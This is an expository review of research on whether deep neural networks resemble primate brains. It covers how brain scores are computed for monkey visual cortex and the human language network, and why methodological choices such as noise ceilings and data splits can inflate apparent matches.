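# Do Deep Networks and Primate Brains Converge? Evidence from Visual Cortex and Language Areas

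## How a network is compared with a brain area

Deep neural networks are computer programs built from layers of simple units, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Training changes the weights until the network does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or guessing the next word of a sentence. For more than a decade, neuroscientists have used these networks as models of the brain. They give a network the same pictures or sentences they give a monkey or a person, and test whether activity in the network predicts activity in the brain, which it often does. In 2014, networks selected for recognizing objects predicted the responses of neurons in monkey visual cortex, and in 2021, language models similarly predicted activity in the language areas of the human brain, although no brain data was used to build either kind of network.

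A network built for a task may resemble the brain area that does that task because a hard task has so few good solutions that evolution and engineering arrive at similar ones. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue for this on mathematical grounds in *Contravariance Theory*, though they grant that a correlation between models and brains does not obviously justify the conclusion. Alternatively, almost any large network might match the brain area about as well, or the method of comparison might produce much of the match. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how resemblance is measured, and the score depends on more choices than are apparent from a headline percentage.

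### The brain areas and the recordings

Studies of vision focus on the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas (V1, V2, V4 and inferior temporal cortex, or IT) that supports object recognition in primates. Neurons in V1 respond to edges. At the end of the chain, the activity of a population of IT neurons is enough for a simple classifier to tell a car from a face despite large changes in position, size and pose. The usual models are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image and stack many such layers.

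Language studies examine the language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond selectively to language. Researchers locate it in each person by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read nonwords. The models compared with it are language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or a missing one.

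The data come from three recording methods. Electrode arrays implanted in the cortex of monkeys count the electrical spikes of one or a few neurons at each site. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in the human brain. It is slow, and each measurement covers a voxel, a small block of tissue that contains a very large number of neurons. Electrocorticography (ECoG) records from electrodes on the surface of the human brain, usually in surgical patients, and is much faster than fMRI. So "predicting the brain" can mean predicting spike counts in one paper and blood oxygen in another.

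### The standard procedure

Most researchers in the field use the same method. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) applied it to V4 and IT, and *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) extended it to sentences and stories.

The experimenters show the same stimuli to the brain and to the network. They record the response of each site (a neuron, voxel or electrode) to each stimulus, and they store the activation of every unit in some layer of the network. Then, for each site separately, they fit a linear mapping, a regression that predicts the site's response as a weighted sum of unit activations:

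predicted response = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

Here the *a*'s are the activations, and the *w*'s and *b* are numbers fitted by the regression. Yamins and colleagues call the result a "synthetic neuron". The network's own weights stay frozen, so the brain data affect only the regression.

The regression in the last step has many adjustable weights, however. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026), a study of people watching short videos, used 5,919 features for each network layer and had 1,000 video clips for fitting their weights. With more weights than clips, an unconstrained regression could reproduce the fitted responses perfectly and still fail to predict responses to new clips. Researchers guard against this by penalizing large weights and, above all, by testing the regression on stimuli that were not used to fit it. Schrimpf and colleagues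 fitted on 80 percent of the stimuli and predicted the responses to the other 20 percent. They did this five times, holding out a different fifth each time. The raw score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses on the held-out stimuli.

Researchers must also choose which layer of the network to compare and which stimuli to hold out. They usually try many layers and report the best. If the sentences come from connected passages, a random split puts neighboring sentences in both the training and held-out sets, which later caused serious problems for the language results.

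### The noise ceiling

When a monkey sees the same photograph twice, the same neuron fires a different number of spikes, so even a perfect model of that neuron would fail to predict part of the recording. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, which is the best score any model could reach given how unreliable the recordings are. They divide a model's raw score by this ceiling, and the result is roughly what they call a brain score.

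There are two common ways of dividing. Write *r* for the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, and *c* for the highest correlation that the noise allows:

normalized correlation = *r* / *c*

normalized explained variance = *r*² / *c*²

The second version uses squares because the squared correlation is the share of the variation in responses that a linear prediction explains. Schrimpf and colleagues report the first version, and Yamins and colleagues report the second.

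Suppose a network has a raw correlation of 0.28 and the ceiling is 0.40. Its normalized correlation is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70, and its normalized explained variance is 0.28² / 0.40² = 0.49. One paper could therefore report 70 percent and another 49 percent for the same network, neurons and predictions. The two scales agree at zero and at 100 percent and differ most in the middle, where a normalized correlation of 0.50 corresponds to an explained variance of 0.25. Percentages from different papers may not be comparable until someone has checked which formula each paper used.

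The ceilings differ too. Yamins and colleagues based theirs on how much each site's response varied from one trial to the next. Schrimpf and colleagues predicted one person's responses from those of the other participants, then extrapolated to an infinitely large pool of people. A perfect score against the second ceiling means the network predicts a person's responses about as well as other people's responses would. This ceiling leaves out any part of a person's response that is reliable but peculiar to them.

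Ceilings can also be low. The three language datasets of Schrimpf and colleagues had ceilings of 0.32, 0.20 and 0.17, expressed as correlations. A network that reaches 100 percent of the highest of these ceilings accounts for about a tenth of the variance in the actual recordings. Most of the remaining variance may well be noise that no model should predict, but small errors in estimating such a low ceiling can noticeably change the score. If a ceiling estimated at 0.17 were really 0.20, a score of 100 percent should have been 85 percent.

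Höfling and colleagues computed two references for the same fMRI data. They predicted one person's brain responses from another person's to get the lower reference, and from the average of everyone else's, which is less noisy, to get the upper one. The upper reference was substantially higher. They followed an earlier proposal and used the lower one for their normalized scores. This brings out extra differences between networks, but they doubt that those differences mean much when so much variance remains unexplained.

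### Comparing without a fit

Researchers can also compare a network with a brain area without regression, using representational dissimilarity matrices. Each matrix is a table of how differently a system responds to each pair of stimuli. For the brain area, researchers calculate each entry as one minus the correlation between the two response patterns across all recorded sites. They then build the same table from the network's units and correlate the two tables. Because the rows and columns are stimuli, nobody has to decide which unit corresponds to which neuron. If a brain area responds almost alike to two faces and very differently to a face and a chair, a matching network has to do the same. For the 102 test clips of Höfling and colleagues, each table holds 5,151 distinct pairs.

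This test is stricter in one respect, since every unit counts equally and no regression gives more weight to the useful ones. A network could have all the features found in IT but in the wrong proportions, and so score badly. Something like this seems to happen. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, compared nine networks with human IT. Trained networks accounted for 57 percent more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, and fitting the features to the brain data improved the match by a further 124 percent. They concluded that the relative prevalence of different features in human IT does not readily emerge from training.

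Some studies combine the two methods. Schrimpf and colleagues checked their language results with dissimilarity matrices that involved no fitting, whereas Yamins and colleagues built the network's matrix from the responses their regression predicted. A comparison of dissimilarity matrices may therefore still depend on regression.

Matching dissimilarity matrices do not prove that two systems have the same internal organization. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and deliberately altered how the units were organized. Scores based on dissimilarity matrices did not change significantly, even though the networks were wired differently.

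### Why a high score does not identify the right model

The most basic control is an untrained network, which has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. Suppose the untrained network scores 0.50 and the trained one scores 0.60. Training on the task then accounts for at most 0.10 of the score, and the architecture and the regression account for the rest. Schrimpf and colleagues found that untrained language models scored well above chance. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge the same pattern across the field, but add that untrained networks typically score below trained ones.

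Trained networks are also hard to tell apart. Höfling and colleagues tested 47 vision models against fMRI recordings from ten people. V-JEPA 2, which learns by filling in missing parts of videos, scored highest. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and a network trained to recover the three-dimensional layout of scenes scored almost as well. In most brain regions, several networks were statistically about as good as the best one. These networks differ in training data, objective and architecture, so they can hardly all be the right account of visual cortex.

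With a real brain, nobody can check whether the procedure would pick out the right model if it were among the candidates, because nobody knows which model is right. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran this check on simulated data, where they knew the right model. Their study tests fits to human behavior, not brain recordings, but it uses the same general kind of linear fitting.

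Avitan and Golan first fitted a linear transformation to each of 20 vision models, using 4.5 million human judgments, so that images people treated as similar came out as similar in the model. For each judgment, a participant saw three photographs from a set of 1,854 and picked the odd one out. Avitan and Golan also adjusted the randomness of each model's choices to match that of people, whose answers agree with the majority of other participants about 68 percent of the time. After these adjustments, several models predicted the human choices nearly as well as the noise in those choices allowed, and none was significantly better than all the others.

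Avitan and Golan then tested whether this comparison could identify the model that had generated the data. They used one of the fitted models to simulate participants' responses to new odd-one-out trials. They then refitted all 20 models, including the source, to these responses from scratch and selected the one that made the best predictions on held-out images. They repeated this with each model as the source and 30 different samples of trials, for a total of 600 tests at each dataset size. Guessing would identify the true source 5 percent of the time.

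With a few thousand trials, the procedure identified the true source in fewer than 20 percent of tests. With 100,000 trials, which is typical of smaller experiments, its accuracy was still below 50 percent. It did not reach 80 percent even with 4.2 million trials, and it leveled off near 70 percent when Avitan and Golan added ten more candidates. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights did not improve accuracy. The procedure identified even the right type of architecture, convolutional network or transformer, only about 70 percent of the time.

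A model can predict its own synthetic choices less accurately than a rival does, because every model is refitted to those choices. Some models needed a large transformation to resemble people, and they had to relearn it from noisy data. A rival that started out closer to the human pattern needed less adjustment. One version of CLIP made the best predictions in many tests where another model had produced the data. Restricting the transformation made it easier to identify which model had produced the data, but the models then predicted real human choices much less accurately.

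Avitan and Golan say that one cannot infer from their results how severe the problem is for neural data, because brain recordings are continuous and have many dimensions, while each of their trials yields a single choice. However, their test was easier than a comparison with a real brain in one respect, because the candidates always included the true model, which they never do for a real brain.

The choice of measure can also affect whether a network appears as similar to a person's brain as another person's brain is. Höfling and colleagues cite a 2024 preprint by Soni, Srivastava and colleagues, *Conclusions about Neural Network to Brain Alignment are Profoundly Impacted by the Similarity Measure*, as evidence that different measures rank the same networks inconsistently. In Höfling and colleagues' own data, the best networks under linear mapping matched or beat the level at which one person's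 brain predicts another's, leaving no room to measure further improvement in almost every region. They saw no sign of this ceiling when they compared dissimilarity matrices.

*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) found that measures differ in how well they separate trained networks from untrained ones, and that similarity measured by linear mapping tracks similarity in behavior only moderately. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) found that, for models on the public benchmark Brain-Score, scores for matching neurons correlate weakly, and sometimes negatively, with scores for matching behavior.

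A network can predict a brain area well without being similar to it. *Mind over metrics*, in The Transmitter, points out that the brain area may still predict the network badly. For example, a network with very many features can contain what V1 computes along with much that V1 does not. To detect this kind of mismatch, Höfling and colleagues suggest checking whether a model of V1 predicts V1 well and higher areas less well, in the same proportions as another person's V1 does. Every network they tested fell short of the brain-to-brain standard on this check, and the high-scoring V-JEPA models did poorly in most regions.

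Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, also use other brains as the standard, but they use them to set the mapping itself. They propose giving the mapping between a model and a brain area only as much freedom as is needed to match that area in one animal to the same area in another. They want a measure that allows for ordinary differences between individuals but still rejects the wrong models. As they note, the field has little consensus on the correct method.

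## Recordings from monkey visual cortex

### Selecting networks by performance

The idea that optimizing a network for a task makes it resemble the brain rests largely on recordings from two rhesus macaques. Yamins and colleagues implanted electrode arrays in the monkeys and recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. The monkeys held their gaze still while they viewed 5,760 images for a tenth of a second each. Every image showed a computer-rendered object from one of eight categories (animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables). The objects varied widely in position, size and orientation, and each was placed on a randomly chosen natural scene so that the background gave no clue to the category. For each site, the researchers averaged the spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

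They then evaluated thousands of convolutional networks on the same images. A set of 57 parameters described each network, including its number of layers (one to three), its activation thresholds and how widely its units pooled their inputs. The researchers drew the filter weights at random from a range whose ends were among the 57 parameters. This search could therefore select an architecture and the overall statistics of its filters, but it never tuned individual weights, whereas gradient descent, the usual method today, repeatedly adjusts every weight to reduce the network's errors. Only a linear classifier, trained on the network's outputs to measure recognition accuracy, learned from category labels.

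Yamins and colleagues chose 2,016 networks at random, 2,043 by searching for high recognition accuracy and 1,876 by searching for a good fit to IT. Recognition accuracy and IT fit had a correlation of 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among those optimized for recognition. The best networks optimized for recognition predicted IT as well as those optimized for IT fit, but optimizing for IT fit did not produce the best recognizers. Recognition accuracy correlated with IT fit much more strongly than any single architectural parameter did.

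Three-layer networks did poorly on the hardest images, so the team extended the search to combinations of deeper networks. This search, which they called hierarchical modular optimization, used a separate set of images with different objects, categories and backgrounds. It produced the HMO model, a four-layer network with 1,250 outputs. On the original eight categories, the model was as accurate as a classifier using responses from the recorded IT sites, and the classifier's accuracy tracked human accuracy. The older vision models in the comparison were far less accurate when the objects varied a lot.

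The HMO model's top layer explained 48.5 percent of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best older model. Its penultimate layer explained 51.7 percent in V4, compared with 34.1 percent for the best alternative, a model of V2. The V4 result is arguably more surprising, because the search selected networks only by their top layer's output, yet an intermediate layer came to resemble an intermediate area of the ventral visual stream.

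Yamins and colleagues tested whether categorizing objects correctly is enough to predict IT responses. They built an "ideal observer", a hypothetical model with perfect access to the category labels. It predicted IT responses better than chance but significantly worse than the HMO model did, and it explained essentially nothing in V4. Perfect categorization is therefore not enough to predict these neurons' responses well. IT responses also differ among images of the same category, and the HMO model captured some of those differences.

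Architecture alone was not enough either, because many networks from the same family predicted IT poorly. The authors therefore credit the task and the hierarchical architecture jointly. The ideal observer is a limited control, however, because it uses labels and never processes an image. It cannot show how well a program would predict IT if it recognized objects equally well by a very different method. The study had no such program, since none of the older models came close to IT's accuracy on the hardest images.

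### Whether the training needs labels

Later in 2014, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte asked what kind of training matters in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*. They compared dissimilarity matrices from 37 model representations with matrices from IT, based on fMRI from humans and electrode recordings from monkeys who had seen the same pictures.

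In both humans and monkeys, inferior temporal (IT) cortex separates animate from inanimate things and groups human faces with animal faces, even when the faces look very different. None of the unsupervised models, which use no category labels, reproduced these divisions. A deep convolutional network trained on 1.2 million labeled photographs came closest, though no layer of it reached the noise ceiling for human IT. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte then added classifiers for animate things, faces and bodies, and reweighted the network's layers to fit the human data. The combination reached the ceiling on images not used for the fit. They concluded that explaining IT requires supervised training that emphasizes behaviorally important categories.

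The strongly supervised group consisted of the layers of a single network. Other models in the study used hand-designed features, and the two weakly supervised ones had learned from only 884 images. The best-performing network differed from the other models in architecture and amount of training as well as in its use of labels, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of labels.

Results from self-supervised networks have since undermined the conclusion. These networks learn from unlabeled images, for example by predicting a hidden part of a picture from the rest. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested 135 networks, ten of them self-supervised, on recordings from monkey IT and found that self-supervision made no difference to the overall pattern. V-JEPA 2, which scored highest in the comparison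 by Höfling and colleagues, is also self-supervised. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, followed a self-supervised network through training and found that its average correlation with human fMRI responses rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

Training a network to name objects is therefore only one way to produce a good match. If a shared task explains the resemblance, that task must be broader than categorization, such as building a description of natural images that is useful for many purposes. This broader explanation is harder to test because it no longer specifies a single task.

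### Whether better networks still fit better

As the 2014 correlation suggested, building better vision systems also produced better models of IT for a while. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, plotted networks' IT scores on Brain-Score against their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs. The best scores rose until accuracy reached about 70 percent, at which point the networks explained about half of the neural variance. Beyond that, scores fell as accuracy improved. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on a version of ImageNet, predicts IT about as well as a small network from 2019.

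Yamins and colleagues used these same Brain-Score recordings, so the decline might have been a quirk of one dataset. That is less likely given a 2023 study by Linsley and colleagues, which found the same trade-off in two other IT datasets on Brain-Score and in new recordings from two further monkeys. The new recordings were limited in scope, though, because they came from regions selected for their response to faces, and each monkey saw only 14 images, with its gaze directed to many different points on each.

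The researchers used those gaze positions to map which parts of an image drove the neurons. The neurons responded strongly to faces and other objects, while the best-fitting units of highly accurate networks often responded to the background. The team then trained six networks to recognize objects while relying on the image regions that people had marked as important. These networks predicted IT significantly better than any of the others. Deep networks can therefore avoid the decline, but these six needed extra information from people to do so.

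Published networks differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to know what causes such a trend. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying architecture, size and amount of data under controlled conditions. They compared each network with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and checked whether it confused the same objects as primates do. They summarized the results with two curves, where *C* is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations:

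neural fit = 0.48 − 0.55 *C*^(−0.16)

behavioral fit = 1 − 1.4 *C*^(−0.06)

As *C* grows, the second term in each equation shrinks toward zero. Neural fit therefore levels off at 0.48, while behavioral fit keeps climbing toward a perfect score of 1. On these curves, going from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations raises neural fit from about 0.42 to 0.45 and behavioral fit from about 0.39 to 0.54. The 0.48 is based on correlations, so it is not comparable with the HMO model's 48.5 percent of explained variance. It is also an extrapolation for these architectures trained on object classification, and another kind of training could have a different limit.

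A network can thus come to make more human-like errors while its internal activity hardly becomes more brain-like. This counts against the view that performance and neural resemblance rise together, at least at high levels of performance. The controlled study found that resemblance levels off, whereas Linsley and colleagues found that it declines, and the difference may come from the training methods of the newest published networks. Neither study supports the idea that better object recognition alone will improve models of IT.

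Training data seems to matter more than network size. Gokce and Schrimpf estimated that most extra computation should go toward training on more images. The kind of image mattered too. Training on handwritten digits barely improved the match, and a dataset of places helped less than general collections of objects.

Raugel and colleagues found something similar in human fMRI. Increasing a network from 21 million to 1.1 billion weights raised its average correlation with the brain data only from 0.096 to 0.107, far less than the gain from training. They also trained three otherwise identical networks on 10 million images each, one on ordinary human surroundings, one on satellite views and one on cells under a microscope. All three improved with training, but the one trained on human surroundings matched the brain best. Raugel and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to simple features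 such as color and texture or to the meaning of the scenes. The people scanned had also viewed ordinary scenes, which may have favored that network.

Some recent studies find that networks that perform better also fit brain data better. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision models with higher ImageNet accuracy predict human fMRI responses more accurately. *Alignment between Brains and AI*, which covers 630 vision and language models, reports a correlation of 0.53 between performance and fit for the vision models. These results may be compatible with the monkey results. A correlation across all the models can be positive because weak networks fit badly, even if fit does not improve further among the best ones. fMRI could also miss differences that electrodes detect.

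Performance may also be a proxy for another factor. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke the representations of 162 networks into simpler dimensions, such as one that groups images of animals or food. Networks whose dimensions recurred in many other networks better predicted responses in macaque IT. Neither size nor performance explained which dimensions recurred.

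Part of what the networks miss may be in the timing of the responses. The 2014 study averaged spikes over a single early window. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) tracked responses at 131 IT sites while two monkeys watched 300-millisecond videos. Feedforward networks, which have no loops, predicted a significant share of the early response, from about 90 to 180 milliseconds, but did much worse from about 480 to 570 milliseconds. Networks with simple loops did no better overall, while networks trained on video predicted the late responses of some neurons better. A good score on early responses to still images therefore leaves much of IT's activity untested.

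### Predicting the effects of an intervention

All of these studies compare a network with brain responses to images that were chosen without it. A more demanding test is to use the network to design images and then see whether the brain responds to them as predicted. In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to synthesize images intended to drive chosen V4 sites in macaques more strongly than ordinary pictures do. The images often had this effect, although they looked nothing like the photographs the network was trained on.

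This is good evidence that the network's predictions are accurate even for unfamiliar images, but weaker evidence that training on a task explains this accuracy. Linsley and colleagues point out that networks trained directly on recordings from mouse visual cortex, without a visual task, have also allowed precise control of neurons.

In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) tested the role of optimization more directly. If optimizing for a task shaped IT, then learning a new task might change IT the way further optimization changes a network. They trained three adult macaques to tell apart eight objects, using 800 images, and compared their IT with that of three monkeys that had not learned the task. Both groups passively viewed the images during the recordings.

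Individual IT sites were 63 percent more selective for particular objects in the trained monkeys. Responses across the population clustered more by object, and a linear classifier could identify the objects more accurately. However, untrained IT already contained enough information for a classifier to match the trained monkeys' behavior. Training reduced the number of sites it needed to do so from 142 to 73. Since the monkeys' behavior improved much more than the information in IT, the authors conclude that most of the learning took place in areas that receive signals from IT.

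To see whether optimization predicts changes of this size, Sörensen and colleagues further trained 11 pretrained networks on the monkeys' 800 images. Varying the training procedure gave them 660 networks, of which 208 performed about as well as the monkeys. They then measured how the layer corresponding to IT had changed in each of those 208. The change in selectivity matched that in IT in 80 percent of the networks, the change in clustering in 61 percent, and the change in classifier accuracy in 36 percent. Only 59 of the 208 matched on all three.

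The researchers then examined properties that they had not trained the monkeys to report. In the trained monkeys, IT carried more information about an object's position and size, but not detectably more about its rotation. The 59 matching networks predicted the gains in position and size information better than networks that had matched IT on none of the original measures. Flexible fitting is a less plausible explanation for this result because the researchers had selected the networks using other measurements.

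The evidence is still limited. The experiment compared different monkeys, only three in each group, rather than the same monkeys before and after training. A network counted as matching if its change fell within the uncertainty of the IT measurement, which was wide. For selectivity, the accepted range ran from 0.008 to 0.029, so two networks could both match even if one had changed more than three times as much as the other. Of the 208 networks, 149 learned the task as well as the monkeys but failed to match IT on at least one measure, so reaching the same performance evidently does not make a network change as IT does. All three training methods also used gradient descent, so the experiment cannot show that the brain learns by gradient descent rather than by some other rule that improves performance.

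### Relations between brain regions

Höfling and colleagues used what they call alignment patterns to check whether networks predict different regions in the same proportions as a brain does. They measured how well the activity of one region, such as V1, in one person matched each of the visual regions in another person. This list of scores is V1's alignment pattern. They then made the same kind of list for a network layer and calculated the correlation between the two lists.

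The patterns were consistent from person to person and differed between regions, so Höfling and colleagues could use them as a standard, which every network failed to meet. Networks with nearly identical scores for a region often had very different patterns. For most regions, few networks were among the best on both the ordinary score and the pattern. Under linear mapping, the V-JEPA models predicted V1 and higher regions about equally well, although features become more complex from one region to the next.

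These results come from human fMRI, not from neurons in monkeys. The researchers also averaged each network's activity over each three-second video, which discards the timing within it. To check whether the patterns reflect real brain organization, they compared them with maps of the physical connections between regions in 1,065 people. The patterns and maps agreed better than chance in V1, V2, V3 and three regions outside the ventral visual stream. They did not clearly agree in V4 or the higher ventral regions, the regions most relevant to the claims about object recognition.

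## Recordings from people reading and listening

### The 2021 comparison

Schrimpf and colleagues applied the method from monkey vision to language, comparing 43 models with three sets of recordings from the human language network. The simplest models were word vectors such as GloVe, which give each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. The other models take context into account. Recurrent networks process a text word by word and carry a summary forward, while transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots, use other words directly when computing each word's representation. Some transformers, such as GPT-2, learn to predict the next word from the preceding ones, while others, such as BERT, learn to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides.

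In the main dataset, ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time. In the second, electrodes recorded from five people as they read 52 separate sentences word by word. In the third, five people in a scanner listened to eight stories. The noise ceilings were 0.32 for the main dataset, 0.17 for the second and 0.20 for the third.

GPT2-XL, a version of GPT-2 with about 1.5 billion weights, came close to 100 percent of the ceiling on the first two datasets and reached 32 percent on the stories. These percentages are correlations divided by the ceiling, so a score of 100 percent on the passages corresponds to only about a tenth of the variance in the recordings. On the stories, the raw correlation was about 0.32 × 0.20 = 0.06, or less than half a percent of the variance. For comparison, Schrimpf and colleagues cite a ceiling of 0.82 for recordings from monkey IT.

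Models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. They were also better at predicting how long people take to read each word. Performance on other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, did not correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system, like the models, is optimized for prediction.

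Untrained GPT2-XL still averaged about 51 percent of the ceiling across the three datasets. Random word vectors with equally many features averaged less than 15 percent, so the number of features could not explain the result. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the transformer architecture itself might produce brain-like representations.

### How shuffled splits leak information

These results came from shuffled splits, which assign sentences to the training and test data at random. Random assignment is risky with brain recordings because responses close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. Each passage in the main dataset had three or four sentences, presented eight seconds apart. A shuffled split might train a model on the first, second and fourth sentences and test it on the third. The model can then predict the response to the third sentence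 fairly well just by representing it as similar to its neighbors. Contiguous splits prevent this by holding out whole passages or stories.

For *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contains no information about words, only about which sentences are near each other in the same passage. It gives each sentence a list of numbers that resembles those of nearby sentences in its passage and has nothing in common with those of sentences in other passages. With shuffled splits, it predicted the main dataset better than GPT2-XL did. It also accounted for 82 percent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one of the dataset's two experiments and 63 percent in the other. Idan Blank co-authored both this reanalysis and the 2021 paper.

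With contiguous splits, the wordless model scores zero by design. GPT2-XL's score on the passages fell but stayed above zero. On the stories, Feghhi and colleagues found no brain region that GPT2-XL predicted significantly better than a constant guess. In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) had found a similar drop on the main dataset, from about 0.35 to about 0.10, when they held out whole passages.

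The main dataset has three or four passages on each topic. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, used this to hold out whole passages while keeping a variety of topics in the training data. This addresses the objection that contiguous splits are unfairly hard because the held-out passages may cover topics missing from the training data.

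Shuffled splits also changed which layers looked most brain-like. On the main dataset, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored highest with shuffled splits, whereas the middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. Studies that used shuffled splits to choose a layer may therefore have chosen the wrong one.

### What the models were matching

Feghhi and colleagues then asked how much of the remaining fit simple features could explain. For the untrained GPT2-XL, the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in the passage together accounted for 98 percent of the model's fit in one experiment and 100 percent in the other.

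An untrained transformer can represent both a sentence's position in a passage and its length. GPT-2 adds a distinct vector at each position in the text, so sentences at the same position in different passages get somewhat similar representations even when those vectors are random. The network's random layers also tend to shift activations upward, so longer sentences get larger totals when researchers sum the activations over a sentence.

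AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, also held out whole topics, and their untrained models still scored about half as well as trained ones. They credit attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information across words. The best untrained version they tested had both attention and vectors marking each word's position, so its score may partly reflect the same position effect.

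For the trained GPT2-XL, Feghhi and colleagues added fixed word vectors to the other simple features, sentence length and position. They then measured how much variance GPT2-XL explained beyond all of these features. Suppose GPT2-XL explains 3 percent of the variance alone, the simple features explain 2.5 percent, and the two together explain 3.1 percent. GPT2-XL then adds 0.6 points, a fifth of its own 3, so the simple features account for the other 80 percent of what it explains. In the actual data, they accounted for 81 percent in one experiment and 90 percent in the other. GPT2-XL alone explained only 3 to 4 percent of the variance in the recordings.

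The match is still meaningful, because word vectors carry information about meaning and a language area ought to respond to meaning. Position may matter too, since activity at many sites in the electrode recordings rises over the course of a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning. But transformers are impressive mainly for how they interpret words in context, and these datasets contain little evidence that the brain does this in a similar way. The datasets may also be too small to reveal such a similarity. GPT2-XL has 1,600 features per layer, while the two passage experiments have 384 and 243 sentences, so the regression could easily miss part of what the model represents.

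### Whether better word prediction means a better fit

Hadidi and colleagues retested the correlation between brain scores and next-word prediction on 36 of the original models, using the prediction scores from 2021. With contiguous splits, they found the correlation only when they included the two sets of fixed word vectors, which score poorly on both measures. Among the 34 models that use context, those that predicted the next word better did not fit the brain significantly better on any of the three datasets.

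The apparent advantage of GPT-type models over BERT-type models disappeared as well. Part of it had come from using only the activations at the end of each sentence, which disadvantaged BERT-type models. With that method, GPT-type models did significantly better in 51 percent of pairwise comparisons, even with contiguous splits. When the researchers averaged or summed activations over the whole sentence, the figure was below 10 percent.

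Nastase's *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025) agreed with the criticism of shuffled splits but worried that readers would apply it to the whole field. Many groups had used contiguous splits all along. The review cites a 2022 study by Caucheteux and King, which found that language models that predict words better also tend to fit brain recordings better. This held for fMRI recordings from 100 people and for magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from 95 people. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head with millisecond timing. Antonello and Huth found the same correlation in people who each listened to five hours of stories, but they explain it differently. Nastase also suspects that short passages and isolated sentences reveal little of what language models can do.

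In the published version of their reanalysis, Hadidi and colleagues accept much of this. They reviewed 28 studies of other datasets and found shuffled splits in only one. They limit their conclusions to the three datasets from 2021 and describe the evidence elsewhere as mixed but leaning positive. They also note Caucheteux and King's finding that after some point in training, brain fit no longer rose with word prediction accuracy. The reanalysis therefore removes the best-known evidence that models that predict words better also fit the brain better, but the claim may still be true of people listening to long stories.

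Following a model through training is a cleaner test because the architecture and training text stay the same. AlKhamissi, Schrimpf and colleagues did this with eight models of 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared 34 saved versions of each model with five brain datasets, holding out whole stories or topics for testing. Brain fit barely changed over the first 128 million tokens (words or pieces of words), then rose steeply and peaked by about 8 billion, although training continued to about 300 billion. Brain fit and next-word prediction improved together for about the first 2 billion tokens, after which the correlation faded.

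This could explain some of the disagreement. In a comparison that includes very weak models, better prediction will go with better fit, but in one limited to competent models it may not. Vision networks show a similar pattern, with fit to IT leveling off or falling among the most accurate ones. This pattern does not explain why some studies of long stories find a positive correlation among fully trained models.

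The rise in brain fit followed scores on grammar tests more closely than scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the language network mainly represents linguistic form. The timing is weak evidence for this, since any other ability that improves early and then levels off would show the same correlation. The 2021 study, which compared different models, found no correlation between brain fit and grammaticality judgments.

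### Whether larger models fit better

Nastase's review also cites *Scale matters*, an electrode study in eLife by Hong, Wang and colleagues. They report that models with billions of weights match neural activity during natural language processing better than models with millions. But AlKhamissi and colleagues found that size does not reliably predict fit when every model contributes the same number of features.

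Larger models usually have more units per layer, which gives the regression more predictors, so a larger model could score higher without representing language in a more brain-like way. To prevent this, AlKhamissi and colleagues used only the 128 units in each model that responded most selectively to sentences over nonwords. This makes the comparison fairer but could also discard some of the information a larger model has gained, though they report similar results with other numbers of units. Both findings can be true, since larger models may contain more information that helps predict brain activity without their most language-selective units being any more brain-like.

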